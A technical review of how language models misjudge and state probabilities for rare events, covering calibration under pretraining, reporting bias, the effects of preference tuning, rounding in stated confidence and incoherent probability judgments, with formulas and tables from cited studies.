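If a model misperceives probabilities, the ones it states should be compressed towards the middle even when nothing is at stake. A pull towards a prior near 50% would also raise its estimates for rare events, but by an amount that depends on what the model knows. The effect should be large on obscure questions, shrink as the evidence improves, and nearly vanish when the prompt gives the odds. Telling the model how often similar events happen should also change its prior and so lower its estimates for rare ones. A fixed misperception would distort a 1% chance by about the same amount in every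 case.

The experiments in which people learn probabilities from experience suggest comparing how a model responds to a stated probability of 1% and to a list of 100 past outcomes in which the event never occurred. Given the list, a model that only counts occurrences will estimate a probability near zero, while one that allows for the small sample will estimate something closer to 1%, even when the true probability is 0.1%.

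## What pretraining teaches about rare events

In pretraining, a language model is trained to predict the next token across a large body of text with the lowest average loss. The loss on each token is the negative of the log score, so the best possible forecast gives each token a probability equal to its true frequency as the next token in text of that kind. A finite model may not get close to that frequency, especially for rare tokens. Even if it does, the frequency of a statement in text can differ from the frequency of the event it describes.

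### Why log loss favors calibration

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument for why pretraining should produce calibrated probabilities. Take a group of texts that has a total probability m under the model but makes up a share t of real text. Multiply the probability of everything in the group by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities so that they sum to 1 again. The loss becomes

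loss(s) = constant − t·ln(s) + ln(1 − m + m·s)

and its slope at s = 1 is m − t. If the model gives the group 3% and its real share is 2%, the slope is positive, so making s slightly smaller lowers the loss. Training has a reason to make this change whenever m and t differ, provided that the model is flexible enough to approximate it. Kalai and colleagues apply the argument to one group, the texts whose probability exceeds a certain threshold, and they note that the result is weaker than calibration at every level.

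Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from strings to meanings in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer 70% probability on a set of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its loss by taking some probability away from every wording of that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on meanings exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They then assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. An adjustment is easy only if the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing one.

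Their experiments support this. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated on four sets of questions when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably when they reasoned step by step first. However, the tests measured confidence only in each model's most common answer, so they don't show whether an answer with a 1% probability is right 1% of the time.

### Why the tail gets less protection

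Correcting an error in a predicted probability reduces the training loss less when the event is rarer. Suppose a model gives a continuation twice its true probability. If the true probability is 20%, the error adds about 0.13 bits to the expected loss each time the context occurs. If it is 0.1%, the same twofold error adds about 0.0004 bits, about 300 times less. A model with limited capacity will therefore lower its loss more by improving its predictions of common events.

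The rescaling argument also gives more reason to expect accurate totals than accurate individual probabilities. Suppose two continuations have true probabilities of 1.9% and 0.1%, and a model gives each 1%. The total is right, so rescaling the pair would not help, but the model overstates the rarer one tenfold. It can correct this only by learning from examples to distinguish the two. Even if a situation appears a thousand times in the training text, a continuation with a probability of 0.1% may never follow it. Models pool evidence across situations, but this helps only as far as the situations are similar.

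The Good–Turing estimate, a classic result in statistics, uses the share of observations that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate the total probability of everything that hasn't appeared yet. If 5% of the observations appear only once, about 5% of further draws should be new. This gives the model the total probability of unseen outcomes but not the probability of each one. Kalai and colleagues use the estimate to argue that if 20% of birthdays appear once in the training text, a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

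Low loss on text as a whole doesn't guarantee calibration on a particular subject. Nakkiran and colleagues must assume that their argument holds separately for each set of test questions, which they consider plausible if similar questions make up a reasonable share of the pretraining text. Questions about the failure of a particular bank may be too rare in that text to meet this condition.

### An experiment with a known language

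Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so a model's probabilities for rare sentences are hard to check. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by building an artificial language. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They then trained new models on a million of its sentences and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones, which they could calculate exactly from the first model.

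On 500,000 fresh sentences, the new models underestimated probabilities, and the error grew as sentences became rarer. On the training sentences, one model's error fell to about zero after around five passes through the data, for rare and common sentences alike. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error on fresh ones, but the improvement levelled off before the error disappeared.

The missing probability went to malformed sentences rather than common ones. LeBrun and colleagues damaged the test sentences with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions, and found that the model gave the badly damaged versions too much probability. They conclude that language models tend to spread probability too evenly over possible sequences. This resembles compression, except that rare sentences in the language get too little probability while similar nonsense sequences get too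 much.

An imperfect model will, on average, underestimate the log probability of test sentences drawn from the true language, because the average error equals minus the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's. Part of the headline result was therefore inevitable. The informative findings are that the underestimation grows as sentences get rarer, that it persists with more data, and that the missing probability goes to malformed text.

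A small error at each token could explain much of this. If a model puts 1% of its probability on impossible tokens at every step, a valid sentence of 30 tokens gets about 74% of the probability it should, and one of 100 tokens gets about 37%. Longer sentences are usually rarer, so the error would grow with rarity.

These sentences are also far rarer than the events people ask about. One of the examples, "so what's going to happen?", has a probability of about one in 36 million, and another is near one in 10^18. A forecast read from a single "Yes" token involves only one step, so errors can't build up. But if the model misplaces 1% of its probability at that step and a tenth of that goes to "Yes", the probability it assigns to a 0.1% event doubles.

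### More data and larger models

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tests whether a related error shrinks with scale. It compares a model's entropy, its average uncertainty about the text it generates, with its log loss on human text. The two should match. If the entropy is higher, the model generates unlikely tokens too often.

They explain the mismatch with rare tokens. Suppose the nth most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/n^α. In a large sample of m tokens, the share that appear only once is then proportional to

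m^(1/α − 1)

When a model generates one of these barely familiar tokens, it has to continue from that token, and the text can go off course. For a collection of stories with α of about 1.1, the formula implies that ten times as much data cuts the share by only about a fifth. For computer code, with α of 1.5, the same increase cuts it by more than half. Ordinary text has such a long tail that more data keeps adding new rare items.

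Cao and colleagues then measured the error in base models from four families, with about 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Making a model ten times larger reduced the error on text by only about 11% on average, but halved it on code. For the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the reduction on text was about 26%. That may reflect changes in their training data, which the developers have not fully disclosed.

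This is good evidence that scale alone reduces errors in long generated texts only slowly. It is weaker evidence about single forecasts, because the mismatch is small at the start of a text and grows as the model continues from its own output. An average over all tokens also can't show whether the probability of a particular rare event is too high or too low.

### Odds given in the prompt

Prompts about marbles and coins allow a more direct test, because the prompt determines the right probability. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences in which someone draws a marble blindly from a bag, and measured the probability of each color as the next word. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o put 99.7% on red, although the right answer was about 50%. A crude rule that gives 70% to the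 more numerous color did better than all 12 tuned models in the study.

The colors affected the answers, although they should be irrelevant. With 51 purple and 98 white marbles, Llama-3.1-8B gave purple a probability of 69%. When the counts were swapped, it gave white, now the rarer color, 3%. The correct probability is 34% in both cases. Order mattered too. GPT-4o-mini often favored the color mentioned first, and Llama-3.1-8B often favored the second.

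Base models made different errors. They put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colors combined, and the rest on other ways to continue the sentence. They spread probability between the colors about as widely as they should have, but often in the wrong proportions. Their errors were larger when one of the two numbers was much more common than the other in a large sample of web text. Base models did better on uniform draws from a short range of whole numbers, where they gave the number they rated most likely a probability of 28% on average. The correct figure was 23%, and the tuned versions gave 66%.

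None of the marble problems had an option below about 9%, so they don't test rare events. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) covered the whole range by telling models that a coin lands on heads a given percentage of the time. Base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the stated percentage, and in one family larger models (up to 12 billion parameters) did no better. Tuned models were also biased towards heads, but did better when the stated chance was 0% or 100%. Including sample flips in the prompt worked better than describing the coin. Just three flips improved the probabilities considerably, though even a hundred did not remove the error.

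*Express Your Doubts* argues that 99.7% on red may be a sensible guess rather than a bad probability, because someone who has to guess the color of a marble should always name the more likely one. This objection is fair for many studies of tuned models but weaker here, because Lovering and colleagues explicitly told the tuned models to match their probabilities to the numbers. The objection also can't explain why the names and order of the colors matter.

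Models can often recognize a distribution that they fail to reproduce. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping Against All Odds* that a tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model was good at judging whether a set of outcomes came from a stated probability. When they asked it to generate outcomes, the frequencies missed the stated probabilities by 25 percentage points on average. Giving the probabilities of both outcomes in the prompt, instead of one, cut the average error to 12 points in the best case. The probability that a model writes "heads" is therefore poor evidence of the answer it would give if asked for the chance of heads.

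### Events in text and events in the world

Even a model that matched its training text perfectly could misjudge how common events are, because people leave out what is obvious and report what is unusual. Researchers call this reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) cites Gordon and Van Durme's 2013 example that news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycle crashes are more common.

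Suppose an event happens in 0.1% of cases, and people are 50 times as likely to write about a case when it happens as when it doesn't. The event then makes up 4.8% of the written cases. A model that learned the frequency from these reports would overstate it almost fiftyfold while being perfectly calibrated on text. In log odds, this error is a shift towards "yes" rather than compression. If writers favor events more strongly the rarer they are, the slope also falls below 1. A model could instead understate rare events that are dull or hard to notice, because people seldom write about them. The error should therefore depend on how newsworthy an event is as well as how rare it is, as with people's errors about causes of death in Lichtenstein's study.

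The bias in text is well documented, at least for simple facts. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention an object's color less often when the object has one typical color than when it could have several. *Express Your Doubts* cites evidence that language models are biased towards green bananas, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

Larger models seem to overcome some of the reporting bias in their training text. Earlier studies had found that small models such as GPT-2 amplify it. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked models for the typical colors of objects and concluded that very large ones, such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, can overcome some of the bias. But color may be an easy case. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), which studies models that combine images and text,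 points out that black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same color, so a model can carry over what it learns. Scenes "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so a model needs examples of each.

In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five pretrained models on 1,215 pairs of sentences, one more plausible than the other. The models almost always assigned a higher probability to a possible event, such as a teacher buying a laptop, than to an impossible one, such as a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent, though still better than chance, when both events were possible but one was unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. Models thus seem to learn the difference between impossible and possible events from text alone better than the difference between unlikely and likely ones. But the test only compares the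 probabilities of two sentences, so a model could pass it and still be wrong about a rare event's probability by a factor of a hundred.

Models can also learn frequencies from the accident statistics, medical studies and insurance tables in their training text, rather than by counting stories. A model that draws on these sources could estimate the risk of a plane crash well, even though crashes get heavy news coverage. Studies of typical colors and plausible sentences can't show how often models do this, because testing it requires events with known frequencies. Researchers have used such events, from census records, to check the risk scores of base models.

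## How preference tuning changes extreme probabilities

Few people use base models directly. Developers first train a base model on example prompts and responses (instruction tuning), and most then use preference tuning to steer it towards responses that people like. Instruction tuning still minimizes log loss, though on far less text. Preference tuning replaces log loss with a reward, and a model can get the highest reward without having accurate probabilities.

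The best-known method of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

### Rewards multiply the odds

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model that training started with. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of response y before this training, π(y) its probability afterwards and r(y) its reward. Training tries to maximize

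Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The second sum is the KL divergence of the new model from the old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so r(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

For any two answers A and B, training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

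Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 1% and "No" 99%, and the reward for "Yes" is lower by 3β. Tuning lowers the odds of "Yes" from 1/99 to about 0.0005, so its probability falls to about 0.05%. The same difference in reward would lower a 50% answer to about 5%. If the reward for "Yes" were higher by 3β instead, its probability would rise from 1% to about 17%. With this kind of penalty, an unlikely answer can therefore become more or less likely, depending on whether its reward is higher or lower than the other answer's.

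Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, is designed to reach the same solution. In practice, training stops before reaching that solution, and one network must handle every prompt, so the formula is only a guide to the actual result.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining favors calibration. In their argument, the adjustments that lower log loss are multiplications of the same kind, known as exponential tilting. Preference tuning applies a tilt because raters like the result, whether or not it lowers log loss. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or training on correct answers, although it doesn't rule it out.

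### Rewards for correct answers

For mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers, developers often give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model can't tell a group of yes-or-no questions apart, and the answer to a share q of them is "Yes". Saying "Yes" then earns an average reward of q and saying "No" earns 1 − q, so training changes the log odds of "Yes" by (2q − 1)/β. With no penalty, the best policy is to always give the more likely answer. If q is 30%, the model should always say "No", and its token probability for "Yes" should fall to zero.

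That is a sensible way to guess, as *Express Your Doubts* argues in the case of marbles. But anyone who reads the token probability as a forecast would conclude that the event is impossible.

A stated probability has a different problem, because it doesn't affect the reward. The responses "No, the chance is 1%" and "No, the chance is 40%" are right equally often and earn the same reward, so by the formula, training leaves their relative odds unchanged. Training therefore doesn't favor the accurate number, and the number may drift as training changes the rest of the network. Using a proper scoring rule as the reward would favor accurate probabilities.

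Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense take up this point.

### Early measurements

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large base models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options of multiple-choice questions. An RLHF version, trained to be helpful and harmless, looked very badly calibrated, but dividing its log odds by 2.5 (raising the temperature) largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. The researchers warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no temperature could repair.

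A temperature of 2.5 suggests that the tuned model's log odds were about 2.5 times too large. If the same factor applied at extreme probabilities, answers to which the tuned model assigned a probability of 0.1% would be right about 6% of the time. But the KL formula produces a pure temperature change only if the reward rises in proportion to the logarithm of a response's starting probability. Rewards for correctness produce a different curve. The table applies each change to calibrated probabilities, with an illustrative β of 0.5 for the correctness reward.

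| Calibrated probability | After a correctness reward, β = 0.5 | With log odds multiplied by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.014% | 0.000003% |
| 1% | 0.14% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 31% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The results are similar at 40% but differ more than four-thousandfold at 0.1%. Two answers can't differ in expected correctness by more than 1, so a correctness reward divides the odds of all very rare events by about the same factor, here 7.4. A temperature divides the odds by a factor that keeps growing as the event gets rarer. A correction fitted to questions with mid-range probabilities therefore can't show how far a tuned model's 0.1% is from the true probability.

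The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after tuning. It plots the probability that GPT-4 gave each answer option against how often those options were correct, using part of MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The base model was highly calibrated, and the tuned model was significantly less so. The two models scored about equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference. The plot doesn't separate the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF, and its bins are too wide to show calibration at the most extreme probabilities.

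### Risk scores for people in the census

MMLU questions have definite answers, so an ideal forecaster would give every option 0% or 100%. Extreme probabilities are a mistake on such questions only because the model lacks knowledge. Events that nobody could predict from the information given are a better test. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) builds such a test from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey.

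Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models with 2 to 141 billion parameters, including eight pairs of base and tuned versions. Each prompt described a real respondent by characteristics such as age, sex and place of birth, and asked about something the description left open. The five tasks were to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000, had a job, had public health insurance, had recently moved or had a long commute. The researchers obtained probabilities with two kinds of prompt. One offered two lettered answers, and they compared the token probabilities of the letters, averaging over both answer orders. The other asked for the probability as a number between 0 and 1.

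On the income task, which had 160,000 test cases, these were the expected calibration errors:

| Model | Answer tokens, base | Answer tokens, tuned | Stated number, base | Stated number, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | – | 0.24 | – | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
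| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

For comparison, a logistic regression fitted to 1.5 million other respondents had an error of 0.03.

Tuning made the answer-token probabilities worse in six of the eight pairs, but the base models' probabilities were also poor. Base models gave nearly everyone a score close to 50%, while tuned models often gave scores near 0% or 100%. The two versions of Llama 3 70B were equally good at ranking people by their chance of a high income, but on average the base version's confidence was 7 percentage points too low and the tuned version's was 22 points too high.

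The tuned models' scores stayed polarized even when the models had very little information. Cruz and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B between two and ten characteristics per person. Both became less confident when they had less information, as they should. But the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version and from 0.16 to 0.41 for the tuned one.

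A small calibration error on this task doesn't show that a model can tell who has a high income. About 37% of respondents earned more than $50,000, so assigning everyone a 50% probability would produce a calibration error of 0.13 and a Brier score of 0.25. The base version of Gemma 2B had similar results, with an error of 0.14 and a Brier score of 0.25. A prediction near 50% would be far too high for someone whose true chance was 1%.

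These results seem to conflict with the good calibration of base models on trivia and school mathematics. This may be partly because Nakkiran and colleagues put five worked examples in each prompt, while the census prompts had none. Kadavath and colleagues found that such examples improve calibration. Without examples, a base model's predictions may also reflect uncertainty about how the text continues after a lettered question, which would pull the two letters towards equal probability.

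Asking tuned models for a number lowered the calibration error of eight of the nine on the income task and of most of them on the other tasks. Ranking got slightly worse, probably because the models reused a few values and so gave many people the same score. Cruz and colleagues also conclude that tuning improves the stated numbers, but the evidence is mixed. On income, tuning improved the numbers in four of the eight pairs and worsened them in the other four. On employment, it improved them in five pairs and worsened them in two.

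With 160,000 respondents, the income data probably include thousands of people whose true chance was below 5%, but the reported error uses only ten bins, so it gives little information about them. The prompt that asked for a number also limited how small an answer could be. It already contained "0." and the model added two numeric tokens, so a model that writes one digit per token could not state a probability between 0% and 1%.

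### Confidence as something to reward

In later experiments, stated percentages were less well calibrated than token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. Tuning and the chat format together raised the average calibration error of the answer tokens from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of this increase came from tuning, since it also appeared when they prompted the tuned models without the chat format. When they asked the models for a percentage instead, the average error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned ones.

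The questions differed from those in the census study. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. One option in four is correct, so the stated percentages should average 25%. If all the errors were overestimates, an error of 0.61 would mean an average of about 86%. The tuned models were therefore giving high probabilities to claims that were probably false. When the same answers appeared to come from the user, stated confidence fell by an average of 18 percentage points.

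This shift towards "my answer is correct" raises small probabilities, whereas the sharpening that the KL formula predicts for a model that favors likely answers would lower them. The census questions asked the model about respondents rather than its own answers, so the pressure to judge its own answers correct was absent.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, identified reward models as a likely source of the shift. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test of how well reward models tell good responses from bad ones, and added a random high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to each response. Given two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the response was good or bad. They also ranked the worse response of a pair above the better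 one much more often when the worse one had a high confidence score and the better one had a low score.

A reward that favors high confidence is enough to inflate confidence under the KL formula. Suppose a model reports high confidence 30% of the time and low confidence otherwise, and the reward for high confidence is larger by 2β. After training, it reports high confidence 76% of the time, for right and wrong answers alike. Leng and colleagues saw a similar shift in two pairs of models on commonsense questions. The versions trained with RLHF or DPO mostly gave the highest confidence scores, while the earlier versions used a broad range.

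It is less clear how rewarding confidence affects the stated probability of a rare event. A reward model that scores decisive answers highly might favor "0.1%" over "2%", while one that scores careful answers about danger highly might favor 2%, or even 5%. Leng and colleagues tested confidence in answers, on a scale with no value between 0 and 1 out of 10, so their results don't settle the question.

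### Instruction tuning or RLHF

Most of these studies compare a base model with a finished chat model, which has usually gone through both instruction tuning and RLHF. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, examined the two stages separately and attributed the loss of calibration to instruction tuning. They trained LLaMA-7B for three passes over example responses written either by an OpenAI model or by volunteers. Calibration generally got worse with each pass. The machine-generated examples harmed it more, perhaps because they were less varied. Adding RLHF afterwards did not make calibration significantly worse.

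Instruction tuning can make a model overconfident even though it minimizes log loss, because the argument that log loss favors calibration applies only to text like the training text. If a small dataset has one response per prompt and the model trains on it several times, the model can lower its loss by giving that response a probability close to 100%, even though many other responses would have been as good.

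Other evidence suggests that preference tuning worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. In experiments by Leng and colleagues, models generally gave less accurate confidence scores after RLHF than after instruction tuning alone.

Zhu and colleagues also used a fairly light form of RLHF. They trained only a small set of added weights, a method that harmed calibration less in their instruction-tuning experiments too, and they started from a model whose calibration had already worsened. Their result is good evidence that instruction tuning alone can harm calibration, but it does little to show that the heavier preference tuning of current models is harmless.

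### Shifts that depend on the model family

Tuning can also make a model lean towards "yes" or "no". *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) measured this with pairs of questions about 60 everyday situations. One question asks for the chance of success, for example that a student passes an exam, and the other asks for the chance of failure, so the two answers should add up to 100%. If a model says 70% for success and 45% for failure, the extra 15 points are its skew, which counts as optimism.

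Fourteen of the 16 models tested were optimistic, with skews between 4 and 17 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were pessimistic, with skews of −5 and −8 points. When the prompt gave the relevant rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, every model repeated it and the skew was zero.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared base and chat versions of 11 models. Tuning lowered the skew in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. It raised the skew by 54 points in a small Gemma model and lowered it by 3 in a Mistral model, but the Mistral base version gave a usable answer only 11% of the time. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's rewards put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness, though they haven't tested this. Models in a family share much of their training, so the five Qwen pairs are closer to one or two independent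 observations than to five. Even so, the opposite results for Qwen and Llama are good evidence that preference tuning has no single effect on this kind of bias.

"Optimism" is a slightly misleading name for some of the results. GPT-5.4-mini gave both success and failure average probabilities above 50%, so much of its skew was a tendency to overstate the probability of whatever the question asked about, which in log odds is a shift towards "yes". The skew also doesn't measure compression towards 50%, because a model that turns 10% and 90% into 21% and 79% still gives answers that add up to 100%.

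All the situations had plausible probabilities between 20% and 80%, and the effect of a skew on a rare event depends on its form. A skew of 10 points could mean that a model raises each of two 50% chances to 55%. Doing so by multiplying the odds by a constant would raise a 1% chance to only 1.2%, while adding 5 points to every probability would raise it to 6%.

### Evidence close to 0% and 100%

Kadavath and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into true-or-false ones and found that their 52-billion-parameter base model was very well calibrated except near the tails, where it was overconfident. So over-extreme probabilities in a tuned model may have been present before tuning.

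*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its chosen answer to medical licensing questions a probability of about 96%, it was wrong 7% of the time, rather than the 4% expected if it were well calibrated. GPT-3.5 was wrong 45% of the time at the same level of confidence. Both models were overconfident, but this compares two generations of models, not the same model before and after tuning.

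Together with the census scores, these figures are decent evidence that the answer-token probabilities of tuned models are often too extreme. They don't show by what factor a probability of 0.1% is off, and random error could explain some of the excess. For stated probabilities, even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because a preference for decisive answers would lower the probability given to a rare event, while a bias towards "yes" would raise it.

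Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that models can take actions with very low probabilities, which standard calibration measures don't capture. If tuning lowers the probability of a harmful action from 1% to 0.05%, the average error barely changes, but a system that faces the choice 10,000 times a day would take the action about 5 times instead of 100.

A direct test would put the same questions to the base and tuned versions of one model, asking about rare events with known probabilities between 0.1% and 5%, and record both token probabilities and stated probabilities. Researchers have made a similar comparison with Llama models, but for forecasts of numerical quantities.

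## How a model turns a judgment into a stated number

A model states a probability by writing text, so it can write the wrong number even when its judgment is sound. In the census experiments, most tuned models were better calibrated when they wrote a number than when researchers used the probabilities of their answer tokens. Written numbers still have errors, which are worst near 0% and 100%, where a small change in the digits is a large change in log odds.

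### Round numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer quiz and mathematics questions and rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. At least 88% of every model's ratings were multiples of five.

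For two of the models, Dai and Wang also read the token probabilities at the point where the model writes its confidence. Multiples of five received 92% and 94% of the probability on the leading tokens, though they are only 21 of the 101 options. On a scale from 0 to 20, their share fell to 67% and 70%, still far above the 24% of options they make up. Between 71% and 83% of answers were still multiples of five when the scale ran from 0 to 73. Dai and Wang attribute this pattern to how often round numbers appear in pretraining text, which is plausible, but they did not measure those frequencies. Their evidence is that token probabilities closely match the written answers, which would be true whatever caused the pattern.

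Suppose a model judges an event to have a 0.1% chance but writes only multiples of 5%, so it has to write either 0% or 5%. To be right on average, it would have to write 5% one time in fifty and 0% the rest of the time. A model that always rounds to the nearest multiple will write 0%, which means the event is impossible. A model that avoids 0% will write 5%, which overstates the chance fiftyfold. Rounding can therefore make forecasts of rare events too extreme or not extreme enough, depending on whether the model ever writes 0%.

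Some models use the ends of the scale freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of questions, and only 79% of those answers were correct. But it was judging its own answers, which were usually correct, so this is weak evidence of whether it would write 0% for a rare event.

### Other scales and formats

The answer format sets a limit on how small a probability a model can state.

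| Answer format | Smallest answer above zero | Error if a 0.1% event gets that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 0 to 10 | 10% | 100 times too high |
| Whole number from 0 to 20 | 5% | 50 times too high |
| Whole percentage | 1% | 10 times too high |
| Percentage with one decimal | 0.1% | none |
| "1 in N" | no limit | none |

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20 because confidence scores on it separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better. The scale also lowered GPT-5.2's expected calibration error from 0.08 to 0.05. It is a poor choice for rare events because each step is worth five percentage points.

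Changing the scale can also make the judgment itself worse. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave four models problems whose correct probability follows from the numbers in the question. Replacing the 0–100 scale with one from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 raised the average error by about 7 to 12 percentage points, probably because the models had to convert the figures in the question to an unfamiliar scale. They don't have to do this when they rate their confidence in a quiz answer.

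Allowing decimals is a simpler change. In one of Jhang's examples, the prompt describes a keen hiker and birdwatcher and asks how likely he is to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one number, and included 0.5% when asked for five. So models sometimes write fractions of a percent when the prompt allows it, but allowing decimals doesn't ensure that models use them where they should.

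In principle, "1 in N" suits rare events better than percentages do. Suppose a model rounds N to 1, 2 or 5 followed by zeros, so that it writes 1 in 500 or 1 in 1,000 but never 1 in 700. Rounding to the nearest such value changes the probability by a factor of at most about 1.6, however rare the event is. Odds such as "999 to 1 against" have the same advantage. Neither format corrects a judgment that is already ten times too high, and a model may overuse certain values of N just as it overuses certain percentages. Jhang also tested frequencies, such as a number of cases out of 10,000, but used them in the questions, and the models still answered on a numerical scale.

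### Incoherent judgments and the Bayesian Sampler

Researchers can find errors in stated probabilities without knowing the true ones by checking whether related answers fit together. For any events A and B,

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used several such identities. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union by 2025, and put each term of an identity in a separate prompt. When an identity had as many plus signs as minus signs, the combined answers averaged close to zero. With one extra plus sign, the total was too high, and with two extra, it was higher still. People make the same kind of error. Larger models made smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

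This is the pattern to expect if every answer contains the same upward push, because the pushes cancel only when the signs balance. The Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment, supplies such a push. It assumes that a person draws N cases from memory or imagination, counts how many contain the event, and combines the count with a prior worth β imaginary cases for the event and β against it. If the underlying probability is p, the average judgment is

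(N·p + β)/(N + 2β)

With N = 10 and β = 1, an event with a probability of 1% gets an estimate of (0.1 + 1)/12, or about 9.2%. If two such events can't both happen, the chance that one or the other happens gets an estimate of (0.2 + 1)/12, or 10%. The identity above is then off from zero by β/(N + 2β), or about 8.3 percentage points.

The formula is a straight line in probability, so it behaves quite differently near zero from a line in log odds.

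| Underlying probability | Sampler, N = 10, β = 1 | Sampler, N = 100, β = 1 | Log-odds slope of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 8.4% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 17% | 11% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 91% | 98% | 94% |

The Sampler's judgments level off as events get rarer. With N = 10, the sample contains no occurrence of a 1% event about 90% of the time, and the judgment is then 1/12, or 8.3%, the lowest any sample can produce. A log-odds slope also overstates the probability of rare events, but it still gives lower numbers to rarer ones. To distinguish the two, one could ask a model about events with known probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% and check whether its answers level off.

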